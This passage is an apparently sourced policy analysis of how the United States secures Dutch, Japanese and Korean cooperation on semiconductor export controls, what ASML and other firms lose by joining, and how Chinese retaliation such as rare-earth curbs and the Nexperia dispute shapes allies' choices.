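# How the United States tries to win allied support for technology export controls, and how Chinese retaliation shapes the bargain

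## Why American controls on chip technology depend on allies

An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before selling a listed item abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used these controls to keep China from buying the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. American companies build only some of those machines. A Dutch company and several Japanese ones build others that no American firm can supply, and companies in Taiwan and South Korea own most of the leading factories for advanced chips. The United States has therefore spent four years pressing these governments to adopt matching controls, meaning their own controls with the same practical effect. An ally that agrees gives up sales and risks Chinese retaliation, so the policy depends on a bargain whose terms have never been fully public.

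### How the American rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A licence requirement can amount to a ban, depending on how officials treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present policy, applied that presumption to most sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials consider equipment sales case by case if the factory in China belongs to an American company or to a company from certain friendly countries.

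The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and universities that BIS has reasonable cause to connect with activities against American security or foreign policy interests. Selling to any of them requires a licence, even when the same item could be sold to another firm in the same country without one. China's National University of Defense Technology is on the list because it used American processors in supercomputers that US officials believe are used for nuclear explosive work. The 2022 rule also requires American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if nothing they handle is American.

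Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the United States also claims jurisdiction over a good made abroad if the good is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. A chip from a Taiwanese factory can therefore need an American licence to go to China. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the claim to certain foreign chipmaking machines, including machines that merely contain a chip made with American tools. Because so many chip factories use American tools, BIS told exporters to treat even one chip in a machine as a warning sign that the rule applies. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and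 International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, practically every chip in the world now counts as American for this purpose. The 2024 rule largely exempts machines from a list of partner countries and from countries that have adopted equivalent controls, so an ally can avoid the American claim by adopting such controls itself.

ASML's NXT:1980i, a mid-range Dutch lithography machine, had already been through that process under a related rule about American parts. A foreign product bound for China normally falls outside American jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations. In October 2023 the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) cut that allowance to zero for a class of lithography machines that included the 1980i,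 if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. A single controlled American component then brought such a sale under American jurisdiction. ASML had to deal with two licensing systems, and members of the Dutch parliament asked what had become of the country's sovereignty, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

The American rule, however, ceased to apply once the exporting country put the machine on its own control list. In September 2024, the Dutch government regained authority over exports of the 1970i and 1980i by adding them to its list, as Washington wanted. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explained that license applications for both machines would go to The Hague instead of Washington.

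### Where the machines come from

American firms lead in deposition (laying thin films on a silicon wafer), etching (cutting patterns into the films) and process control (measuring the result). Nearly every Chinese chip factory depends on American equipment, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. The October 2022 rule targeted 11 types of advanced machine for which CSIS saw no foreign substitute.

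In 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99% of the world market for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML dominates, and Japan's Nikon makes some of the older types. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron and Screen Holdings also supply equipment for other steps, including cleaning and coating. Taiwan and South Korea matter mainly as chipmakers, though South Korea also has a small, capable equipment industry. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures processors that other companies design, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory, including the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. Washington is mostly concerned with where these companies' chips go and what equipment they install in their factories in China.

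The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, explains that a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million. The Netherlands has blocked their sale to China since 2019. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML executives that one might be operating there anyway, and that the company denied it.

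The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV) with a wavelength of 193 nm, which passes through conventional lenses. In the immersion version, a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. ASML also ships about 90% of these machines. A DUV immersion machine can produce the finest features only by exposing the same layer two, three or four times, a technique known as multi-patterning. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, was selling 7 nm chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. The method is slow and wasteful. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's, with as few as 20% of the chips usable. Chinese firms have been willing to pay the extra cost, so Washington and The Hague, which agreed on EUV years ago, now argue about the older machines.

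### Backfilling

Backfilling means foreign firms taking over sales that another country's controls have forbidden. American controls risked creating this problem for the types of chipmaking equipment in which American firms specialised. According to CSIS, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had stayed out of those fields because a rival product would cost billions of dollars to develop and might win only a small, unprofitable share of the market. Once American firms had to leave China, a newcomer could have had that large market to itself, and could later have used its position to challenge the Americans elsewhere. CSIS thought that China alone would need decades to replace the American equipment, but that with Dutch or Japanese help it might need as little as a year or two. The shorter figure is in tension with CSIS's own account of how hard these machines are to copy, and is best read as a worst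 case.

Companies raised a version of the same worry when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on its 2022 rule. Many said that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts to escape American jurisdiction, leaving the controls useless and American suppliers poorer. BIS answered that it had narrowed the controls and adjusted its licensing to limit the damage, which concedes much of the point. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, set two tests for any control in his February 2023 Senate testimony, *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*. The control should stop the buyer from getting the item from any source, and it should not give the market to foreign competitors. Wolf argued that a unilateral control will usually fail both tests in time unless allies adopt it too.

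Wolf's second test matters for the bargain because allies have no reason to share it. Matching controls keep machines out of China, but they also stop Dutch and Japanese firms from profiting from sales that American firms give up. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official in the Trump administration, told Congress in June 2025, "We can't have a situation where other countries undermine US export controls by backfilling." Kessler threatened unilateral action if the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate.

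### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot carry these controls

An export control is unilateral if one country imposes it, and multilateral if it comes from a large standing body with a common control list. For civilian goods with military uses, that body is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China.

Every member must consent before an item is added to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. Members can add items only about once a year, and CSIS found that an addition can take three years even in favourable conditions. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* reports that Russia has vetoed updates since 2022. Russian cooperation would not solve the problem, because the American rules are aimed at China and the arrangement's founding document forbids directing it against any particular state.

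The existing list also misses the machines in dispute. It covers lithography equipment that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV machines but excludes DUV immersion machines, whose light is exactly 193 nm. A second criterion, the smallest feature a machine can print, doesn't cover them either, because the prescribed formula ignores multi-patterning. When industry complained in 2023 that Washington had bypassed Wassenaar, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it was acting in anticipation of the members' agreement. That agreement seems unlikely because Russia holds a veto.

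The remaining option is plurilateral control, in which a small group of supplier countries agrees on the same restrictions. Countries outside the group cannot block it, but no common law backs it, so each government has to find the power in its own statutes and can decide how far to go. The Netherlands, for example, could not count on an EU-wide control on chipmaking machines, which would need the consent of every member state. It relied instead on an article of the EU's export regulation that lets a single member control unlisted goods for public security reasons. Japan used a foreign trade law from 1949.

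### The bargain of January 2023

The United States consulted its allies before imposing its controls alone in October 2022. According to CSIS, it did not wait for them because Chinese companies, expecting controls, were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because it wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear a burden it refused itself. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the controls in late January 2023, after talks in Washington.

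The United States, the Netherlands and Japan published no text of their agreement. Some officials told CSIS they preferred the word "understanding" to "deal" because details were still open, and all three governments kept quiet in the hope of making China less likely to retaliate. Sources with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Dutch and Japanese would restrict advanced lithography machines and prevent their companies from supplying substitutes for restricted American machines. CSIS inferred the rest from the American thresholds and Dutch law, including that the restrictions would begin at DUV immersion machines, which the later controls confirmed.

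Very little is known about what Japan and the Netherlands received in return. CSIS records no payment, trade concession or promise of compensation. It says Washington has shown that it "will work to protect the interests" of those who join, but doesn't specify how. The closest thing to an inducement it identifies is the December 2022 decision to put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's most advanced lithography company, on the US Entity List, which made it harder for SMEE to obtain foreign light sources and mirrors. CSIS called this "likely a helpful step" towards Dutch and Japanese agreement. ASML and Nikon, as SMEE's competitors, had little reason to object, but the listing's role as an inducement is inferred from its timing and their interests. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* noted that Japan's trade minister also promised more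 public money for Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, alongside the country's controls, but the money was Japan's own. Washington may have given private assurances. As long as the understanding stays secret, outsiders cannot use it to show whether allies need compensation to join.

The Netherlands and Japan announced their controls in March 2023. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter that exports of advanced DUV lithography machines would require a licence. The letter mentioned neither China nor the United States. Japan's controls covered 23 types of equipment, including etching, cleaning and lithography machines, and applied to all destinations to avoid singling out any country. Japan's trade minister expected little effect on Japanese companies' earnings. The Japanese controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September.

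The Dutch and Japanese controls were both narrower than the American rules. As Wolf had warned in February, the understanding contained no equivalent of the Entity List, no limits on what Dutch or Japanese citizens could do for advanced chip production in China, and apparently no controls on helping China build its own chipmaking machines. Japan required licences but did not ban exports outright, and Reuters reported in July 2023 that Tokyo would not apply a presumption of denial. The Dutch threshold left out ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines. Multi-patterning depends on aligning each chip layer with the next, which these machines do slightly less accurately than newer models. Washington closed that gap in October 2023 by using its authority over the machines' American parts, and the Dutch took over the licensing eleven months later. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the new Dutch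 trade minister, Reinette Klever, said the country acted "for reasons of security", while ASML called it a technical change and expected no financial effect.

### Stockpiling in the gap

Chinese companies used the nine months between the American rule and the first allied control to buy chipmaking equipment. China's imports of this equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data that CSIS cites. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. It is unclear from these figures how much of the increase was stockpiling and how much was ordinary growth, since China was also building many factories for older chips. But one would expect a jump of that size just before the controls began if buyers knew the date.

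From late 2023, ASML needed an American licence to ship the 1980i, an older immersion machine, to a factory making advanced chips. Critics of the Dutch are therefore somewhat too harsh when they date the end of the gap to September 2024, as they often do. Just Security describes the older immersion machines as in effect unlicensed until then, and Fedasiuk and Torres speak of a two-year window. Sales to everyone else did stay open. ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, said the 1980i was off limits to "a handful of fabs" (chip factories) but not to the vast majority of Chinese customers (Bits&amp;Chips, 2023). The control was weak because it depended on what the buyer's factory was supposed to make, and the United States was as responsible for that as the Netherlands.

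ASML sold nearly $12 billion worth of equipment and services to China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese buyers received close to 90 of the 129 machines of the relevant immersion type that ASML shipped worldwide that year, based on China's 70% share of ASML's immersion sales. They calculate that these machines, at 275 to 330 wafers an hour, could support several million wafers of 7 nm-class production, far more than Huawei needed for the 800,000 AI processors it reportedly shipped in 2025. This is an upper limit, since reaching it would require the factories to devote the machines to advanced chips, and most Chinese plants make older ones. But even a fraction of that output would matter, and later sales controls cannot remove machines already delivered.

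### The quarrel over servicing

A lithography machine needs specialist maintenance about every six months, and ASML often sends its own people to do it. Restricting this servicing can therefore limit China's use of machines it already owns. In October 2022, the United States required its citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. Its allies did not follow. CSIS found that they restrict services only in connection with weapons of mass destruction and, unlike Washington, do not treat making advanced chips as weapons work. A Dutch engineer may therefore be free to do work in a Chinese factory that an American engineer would need a licence to do.

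Fedasiuk and Torres argue that without limits on servicing, China's existing chipmaking machines could run indefinitely and undermine every other restriction. The Dutch government has so far resisted such limits. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. On 26 November, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill's restrictions go "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year.

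## What an ally loses by joining, and when joining is worth it

When an ally adopts export controls that match those of the United States, its companies immediately lose sales. They may later lose servicing income and research money, and some customers may never return. Changing the law at another country's request also hurts the ally's government politically, and China may retaliate. Company accounts allow rough estimates of some of the financial losses, especially for ASML.

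### ASML's business in China

China provided 29.1% of ASML's total sales in 2025, down from 36.1% in 2024, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. Published figures for 2025 range from 27% to 33%, mainly because writers confuse machine sales with total sales, which include servicing and upgrades. The 33% is China's share of machine sales, which TrendForce, a market research firm, took from the company's results presentation. Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) wrongly describes it as a share of total sales. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* gives full-year shares of 27% for China and 16% for the United States. Both numbers match the shares of machine sales for the first quarter alone in *ASML Q1 2025 slides*, so CSIS probably used quarterly figures by mistake.

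| Period | China's share | Share of what | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36.1% | Total sales | €10.2 billion |
| First quarter of 2025 | 27% | Machine sales | – |
| 2025 | 33% | Machine sales | €8.1 billion |
| 2025 | 29.1% | Total sales | €9.5 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | About 20% | Total sales | €8.9 billion |

China's share of ASML's sales is expected to fall to 20% in 2026, but the expected fall in euros is much smaller. In October ASML forecast total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the year, according to *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A fifth of that is about €9 billion, only slightly less than in 2025. China's share is shrinking mostly because the AI boom has increased ASML's sales elsewhere.

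ASML has underestimated Chinese demand before. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told Reuters in April 2025 that the company's forecast for China's share of sales that year had risen from 20% to a bit over 25%, as Vifflin reported, and the final share was higher. The 2026 forecast is probably more reliable, since ASML repeated it in October with one quarter left in the year.

### How much a wider control would take

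ASML already can't sell China its EUV machines or its most advanced DUV machines, and the cost of going further depends on what the next control forbids. Estimates vary widely for the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict both sales and servicing. JPMorgan's analysts think it could leave ASML's revenue 10% lower than projected and its earnings per share 12% lower (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). The revenue estimate is for 2028 (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Analisten*). If China still provides a fifth of ASML's sales by then, the company would be losing about half of its Chinese business. Earnings would presumably fall further than revenue because research and other fixed costs don't shrink when sales do.

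IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that people usually put the loss at $1 billion to $1.5 billion of servicing revenue, but that up to $9 billion of Chinese sales could be at risk. The lower figure can be checked against ASML's accounts, where total sales to China minus machine sales leave about €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades in 2025. That covers machines of every type, so a ban on servicing only the advanced ones would cost less. In JPMorgan's worst case, ASML would lose up to half of what it earns from servicing immersion machines in China, and Chinese demand for its less advanced equipment would fall by about a third.

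Not all lost sales to China become lost profit, because other customers may buy the machines instead. In remarks quoted in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Dassen told investors in July 2024 that ASML plans around global demand for wafers, and that it doesn't matter which country produces them. Sales since then partly support this. ASML's sales to Taiwan nearly doubled to €8.3 billion in 2025, rising from 15.4% of its total sales in 2024 to 25.5%. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need.

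But the boom is strongest in EUV machines, which ASML cannot sell to China. At the start of 2026, ASML expected EUV revenue to rise significantly and revenue from its other machines to stay about the same. In 2025, stronger Chinese demand for DUV machines had made up for weak demand elsewhere. A ban on DUV sales to China would therefore have hurt ASML that year, even though the company as a whole was doing very well. Servicing income is even harder to replace, because the machines that need servicing are in China.

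### Research money and lost customers

Equipment companies often argue that Chinese revenue pays for the research that keeps them ahead. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warned that lost sales could eventually weaken American toolmakers' research. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, or 14.4% of its sales. At that rate, its Chinese business supported about €1.4 billion of research. But ASML also returned €8.5 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, so it could lose the Chinese contribution without cutting research if its shareholders accepted less. A smaller toolmaker with thinner margins would have a harder choice.

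Customers may also leave permanently. A Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML has more reason to help a domestic rival improve, and may stay with that rival even if the controls end. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, does not regard Chinese lithography companies as a competitive threat. He said in October that their progress is not significant and that they lack motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). In the same week, Dassen warned that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The two statements are compatible if Chinese firms lack motivation because their customers can still buy from ASML. One would also expect both statements from a company that wants to reassure investors and stop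 a bill.

Some of these customers will leave no matter what the allies do. According to CSIS's *New Momentum*, China introduced a rule in December 2025 that requires its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. An ally's loss from joining therefore includes only the customers who leave because of its own controls.

### Japanese, American and Korean companies

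Tokyo Electron has so far suffered less than Japanese industry feared. CSIS's *True Impact* compared the accounts of the world's six largest equipment companies from 2016 to 2024, with estimates for 2024. Tokyo Electron and Advantest, the two Japanese companies in the group, did better in China than in the rest of the world, as did ASML. The three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, saw their Chinese revenue grow faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year. The early controls therefore did not stop the American companies or their allied competitors from growing in China.

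CSIS attributes this growth mostly to stockpiling, which would mean that the companies had postponed part of the cost. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive said that Chinese customers would probably buy less while they absorbed what they already had. ASML's sales to China did fall in 2025, but only by about 7%. The growth figures also don't show what these companies would have sold without controls, including more advanced machines.

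The comparison with American companies depends on the starting point. An ally that joined gave up some of its existing sales, as well as the chance to take over sales that American companies had lost. Its companies could therefore be earning more in China than before the American controls and still be worse off than if their government had refused to join.

American workers may have lost more than American toolmakers have. The three companies' equipment sales to China were 1.6 times the value of such equipment shipped there from the United States in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift toward supplying China from other countries began as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to exports from American soil. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* notes that allies do not apply their controls abroad as the United States does, so their companies could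 also keep selling to China through foreign subsidiaries. A company would then keep its profits, while its home country lost jobs and gained little security.

South Korea's losses would be different because Samsung and SK Hynix buy chipmaking equipment for factories they own in China. Without new machines, those factories would gradually become uncompetitive. Since late 2025, both companies have relied on one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines into China, according to CSIS's *New Momentum*. A year is a short time for planning a chip factory. *South Korea should choose friends over foes for semiconductor production* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, still urges Seoul to restrict transfers of technology with military potential. It argues that better access to allied markets would gradually make up for lost exports to China. That may be true, but South Korea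 would lose those exports before sales in allied markets replaced them.

### The political cost

The Dutch and Japanese governments presented their 2023 controls as national decisions, which is harder to do when Congress sets the terms. CSIS's *New Momentum* argues that further controls on DUV equipment would need long and difficult legislative work in both countries, at a time when American tariffs and President Trump's threats against a NATO ally have made cooperation unpopular. The obstacle now is mainly political. The paper overstates the legal obstacle when it says that neither government can control items outside the Wassenaar list, since both did so in 2023.

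In November 2026 Dutch members of parliament called the MATCH Act "unacceptable" in its current form, and Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Pascoe reported. A Dutch minister who later agreed to the same restrictions would have to explain what had changed. Public pressure from Washington can therefore make it politically harder for an ally to agree, even if the commercial loss stays the same.

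### The decision as an inequality

A government deciding whether to join has to compare the result with what would happen if it stayed out. If it joins, it receives a security gain, S, and any incentive Washington offers, T. It loses profit, L, and accepts an added chance, p, of Chinese retaliation that would do damage R. If it stays out, there is a chance, q, that Washington will impose controls on its companies anyway, at a cost of C. Joining is worth it if S + T − L − pR is at least as large as −qC, or, rearranged:

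$$S + T + qC \geq L + pR$$

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that joining would cost an ally $2 billion in profit and add a 20% chance of retaliation costing $10 billion. The right side is then 2 + 0.2 × 10, or $4 billion. Suppose also that the security gain is worth $1 billion and that, if the ally refuses, Washington has a 50% chance of imposing controls that would cost it $2 billion. Those two terms come to 1 + 0.5 × 2, or $2 billion, so Washington has to offer an incentive of at least $2 billion.

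If Washington could protect the ally well enough to halve the damage from retaliation, the necessary incentive would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion. But if protection means compensating the ally for half the damage, Washington would face a 20% chance of paying $5 billion, an expected cost of $1 billion that cancels the saving. Protection is cheaper than cash only if it discourages China from retaliating, limits the damage at low cost, or reassures an ally that especially fears a large loss.

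A credible threat has a similar effect. If the ally were certain that Washington would impose controls, qC would rise to $2 billion and the necessary incentive would again fall to $1 billion. In this example, the imposed controls would cost the ally exactly as much as the profit it would lose by joining, so the two cancel out. The ally would lose the sales either way, so it only has to weigh the security gain and the incentive against the added risk of retaliation.

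When the Dutch government took over licensing for ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines in September 2024, its situation was close to this case, because Washington was already restricting some of those sales.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality treats an ally as a single party that receives all the gains and bears all the losses. In practice the government decides, while most of the direct loss falls on companies. ASML's effective tax rate in 2025 was 17.7%, so a €1 billion fall in its profits would reduce its income tax by roughly €180 million, and not all of that tax goes to the Netherlands. Shareholders would bear the rest of the loss. A government that considered only its own budget might therefore join too readily. The Dutch government considers more than that, since the prime minister, Rob Jetten, has described ASML's technology as a rare case in which both the United States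 and China depend on Europe. An incentive can also miss the companies that bear the losses. Lower tariffs on Dutch exports would do little for a toolmaker that had lost its Chinese customers, and China might retaliate against an industry unrelated to chips.

Lost profits recur every year, but an incentive may be a single payment or a promise that the next administration can withdraw. The political cost has no separate variable, so L has to include an estimate of it, which can't be taken from company accounts. Allies can also join only in part, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023 when they adopted narrower controls than Washington wanted and so reduced their losses.

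The threat of imposed controls and the risk of retaliation also affect each other. China might punish a Dutch company for obeying an American rule even if the Dutch government had opposed it. IO+ reports that under Chinese decrees adopted in 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract to comply with another country's sanctions. If staying out gives an ally little protection from retaliation, joining adds less risk, so p should be smaller.

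Each ally's decision depends on what the others do. Keeping advanced machines out of China makes every ally safer, including those that give up nothing. An ally whose companies matter little to Chinese chipmakers can therefore free-ride, gaining the security while others lose sales. The Netherlands cannot do this, because ASML is so important that a Dutch refusal would undo much of the control. But it still has reason to wait for Japan, because Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in DUV machines and might take some Chinese orders if the Dutch acted alone.

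In the invented example, suppose the $1 billion security gain appears only if both suppliers join. An ally that expects the other to stay out would then need an incentive of $3 billion instead of $2 billion. If each is confident that the other will join, $2 billion is enough. Bringing the suppliers in together, as Washington did in January 2023, can therefore reduce the incentive it has to offer. Each ally is still tempted to apply the rules a little more loosely than the other does.

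### Whether the costs were small and fairly shared

In *U.S. allies are on board for China chip tech controls after all* (2023), Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University, argued that the costs of joining were small and that the coalition had divided them fairly evenly. The United States was paying the most, because its toolmakers, software companies and chip designers such as Nvidia were losing sales. Taiwan's TSMC had to refuse some Chinese orders for AI chips, but these were a small part of its business, and customers were reportedly moving orders to Taiwan from Chinese factories. Few South Korean companies had been planning new investments in China anyway. Japan, which had just decided to double its defence spending as a share of its economy, had security reasons of its own to restrict equipment sales, and the Dutch defence ministry reportedly supported some restrictions too.

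Miller judged the security gain large, the lost profit small and the risk of retaliation low. Joining would then be worthwhile without any incentive, which may be why the public record of the January 2023 understanding contains no payment. Toolmakers' revenue from China later grew, which supports Miller's view of the early costs. But Miller was writing within six months of the American rule, before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect, and relied partly on the absence of Chinese retaliation, which began within months.

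Sojun Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) that the controls impose uneven costs on allied economies, and that Washington must acknowledge and offset those costs if it wants cooperation to last. Park notes that in 2023 some Japanese policymakers and business leaders worried that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt companies with many Chinese customers. Miller, by contrast, saw the decision as politically easy for Tokyo. Both may be right, since a government can find a decision easy even when companies that could lose business object.

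The two arguments also concern different requests. Miller was judging narrow controls that left allies most of their Chinese business. By 2026 Congress was considering a bill that could cost ASML half or more of its business in China. Even if the early costs were shared fairly, that is little reason for the Netherlands to accept the new ones without compensation.

American policy has weakened the claim that the United States bears the heaviest burden. Washington has allowed Nvidia to keep selling some advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, and IO+ reports that Dutch critics cite such exemptions when they ask why ASML should give up more. Park adds that disagreements within the Trump administration over Nvidia's sales have left allies unsure how firmly Washington will hold to its own restrictions. An ally that expects Washington to relax those restrictions has less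 reason to give up its own sales and more reason to ask for early compensation.

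## How China retaliates, and how the risk changes what allies do

Retaliation means economic harm that China imposes on a country or company because it adopted or obeyed an export control. An ally deciding whether to match the American controls needs some idea of how likely and how severe that harm could be. China also uses trade to punish countries over other disputes, so past cases help only if an export control provoked the response.

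China's disputes with other countries are not always about export controls. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) reports that after President Trump announced his "liberation day" tariffs in April 2025, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against any country that made a deal with Washington at China's expense. A country could have provoked that response without restricting any technology exports. Japan has also been in a quarrel with China since late 2025 over remarks about Taiwan by its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Any harm to Japanese companies from that quarrel is poor evidence of how much a chip control would hurt them, though it may affect how much more trouble Tokyo is willing to risk.

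China often officially justifies its measures on other grounds, such as competition law or cybersecurity, so outsiders usually have to infer the link to an export control from the timing or from what Beijing later accepts in exchange for lifting the measure.

### Threats to allies, measures against Americans

When the Netherlands and Japan announced their controls in March 2023, China's foreign ministry threatened to retaliate against both. Its ambassador in The Hague told a Dutch newspaper that the decision "will not be without consequences". China's actions by that spring were more modest than its threats. CSIS found that it had chosen steps that did little harm to China itself, such as refusing to approve mergers of American chip companies and opening a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. China also began a dispute against the United States at the World Trade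 Organization (WTO), where Chinese officials urged all three governments to give formal notice of their arrangement.

The mergers, the review and the dispute all concerned American companies or the American government. They are only loosely connected to the allied controls, since the American rule of October 2022 would have been reason enough for any of them. So the Dutch and Japanese mostly faced threats in those first months, which fits Miller's judgment at the time that the risk to them was low.

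### Minerals

China's strongest general weapon is its dominance in minerals. In 2021 it accounted for 52% of the world's rare-earth mining and 85% of its refining, according to CSIS, and manufacturers have no good substitute for these metals in many electronic products. China introduced export controls on some rare earths in April 2025. In October it greatly expanded them and added controls on certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

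The April controls were part of the tariff war, but the October ones are much more clearly linked to US export controls. China announced them on 9 October, nine days after Washington published a rule extending its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries. The United States later suspended that rule in return for a delay to the Chinese controls, according to *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a law firm's briefing. Because China delayed the October controls within weeks, they had little time to do damage. They were also part of a dispute between Beijing and Washington, to which an ally whose factories depended on Chinese rare earths was exposed whatever its own policy on chips.

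A clause in a 2024 Chinese announcement also banned, in principle, exports to the United States of dual-use goods related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and required stricter checks on graphite. China suspended the clause in November 2025, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The clause did not target any US ally, but governments such as the Dutch and Japanese have to consider that China could impose the same restrictions on their countries.

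### Nexperia and the affiliates rule

The case that did the most visible damage to allies involved much simpler chips than those Washington wants to keep from China. Nexperia makes basic components such as transistors, which carmakers use in airbags, lighting and power systems. Its headquarters are in Nijmegen and its largest factory is in Hamburg, but more than 70% of its chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging, according to Tan. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech, a Chinese technology group, bought the company between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion).

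In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List over evidence that it had helped the Chinese government acquire sensitive American chip technology. Nexperia was a separate company and could still buy American goods freely until 30 September 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published the 50 percent affiliates rule. Under the rule, any company at least half owned by a listed company would face the same restrictions as its owner. This kept listed companies from buying through such subsidiaries, but it also restricted some companies in allied countries.

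The Dutch government had expected this. According to minutes quoted in court papers, American officials told the Dutch at a meeting on 12 June, "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced" (Dutch News, *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June*, 2025). They were referring to Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech. Earlier that month, the Dutch economic affairs ministry had warned Nexperia that new American restrictions could badly hurt its business.

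Since 2023 Nexperia's European managers, with the ministry's support, had been planning to make the company less dependent on China by creating an independent supervisory board and bringing in a Western shareholder. The chief executive rejected the plans and dismissed several Dutch managers. Judges later said it "bordered on recklessness" for him to order Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers, about three times what it needed, from another of his companies.

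On the day the American rule was published, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The government cited "serious governance shortcomings" that could leave Europe without Nexperia's products in an emergency (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The order barred changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), and the minister could block or reverse decisions that threatened the company's future in Europe.

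The Dutch state took no shares in Nexperia and production continued, though commentators often call the intervention a seizure. In October, at the request of board members, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the chief executive and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owned the shares but lost its majority of the votes.

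### The export stop and the car factories

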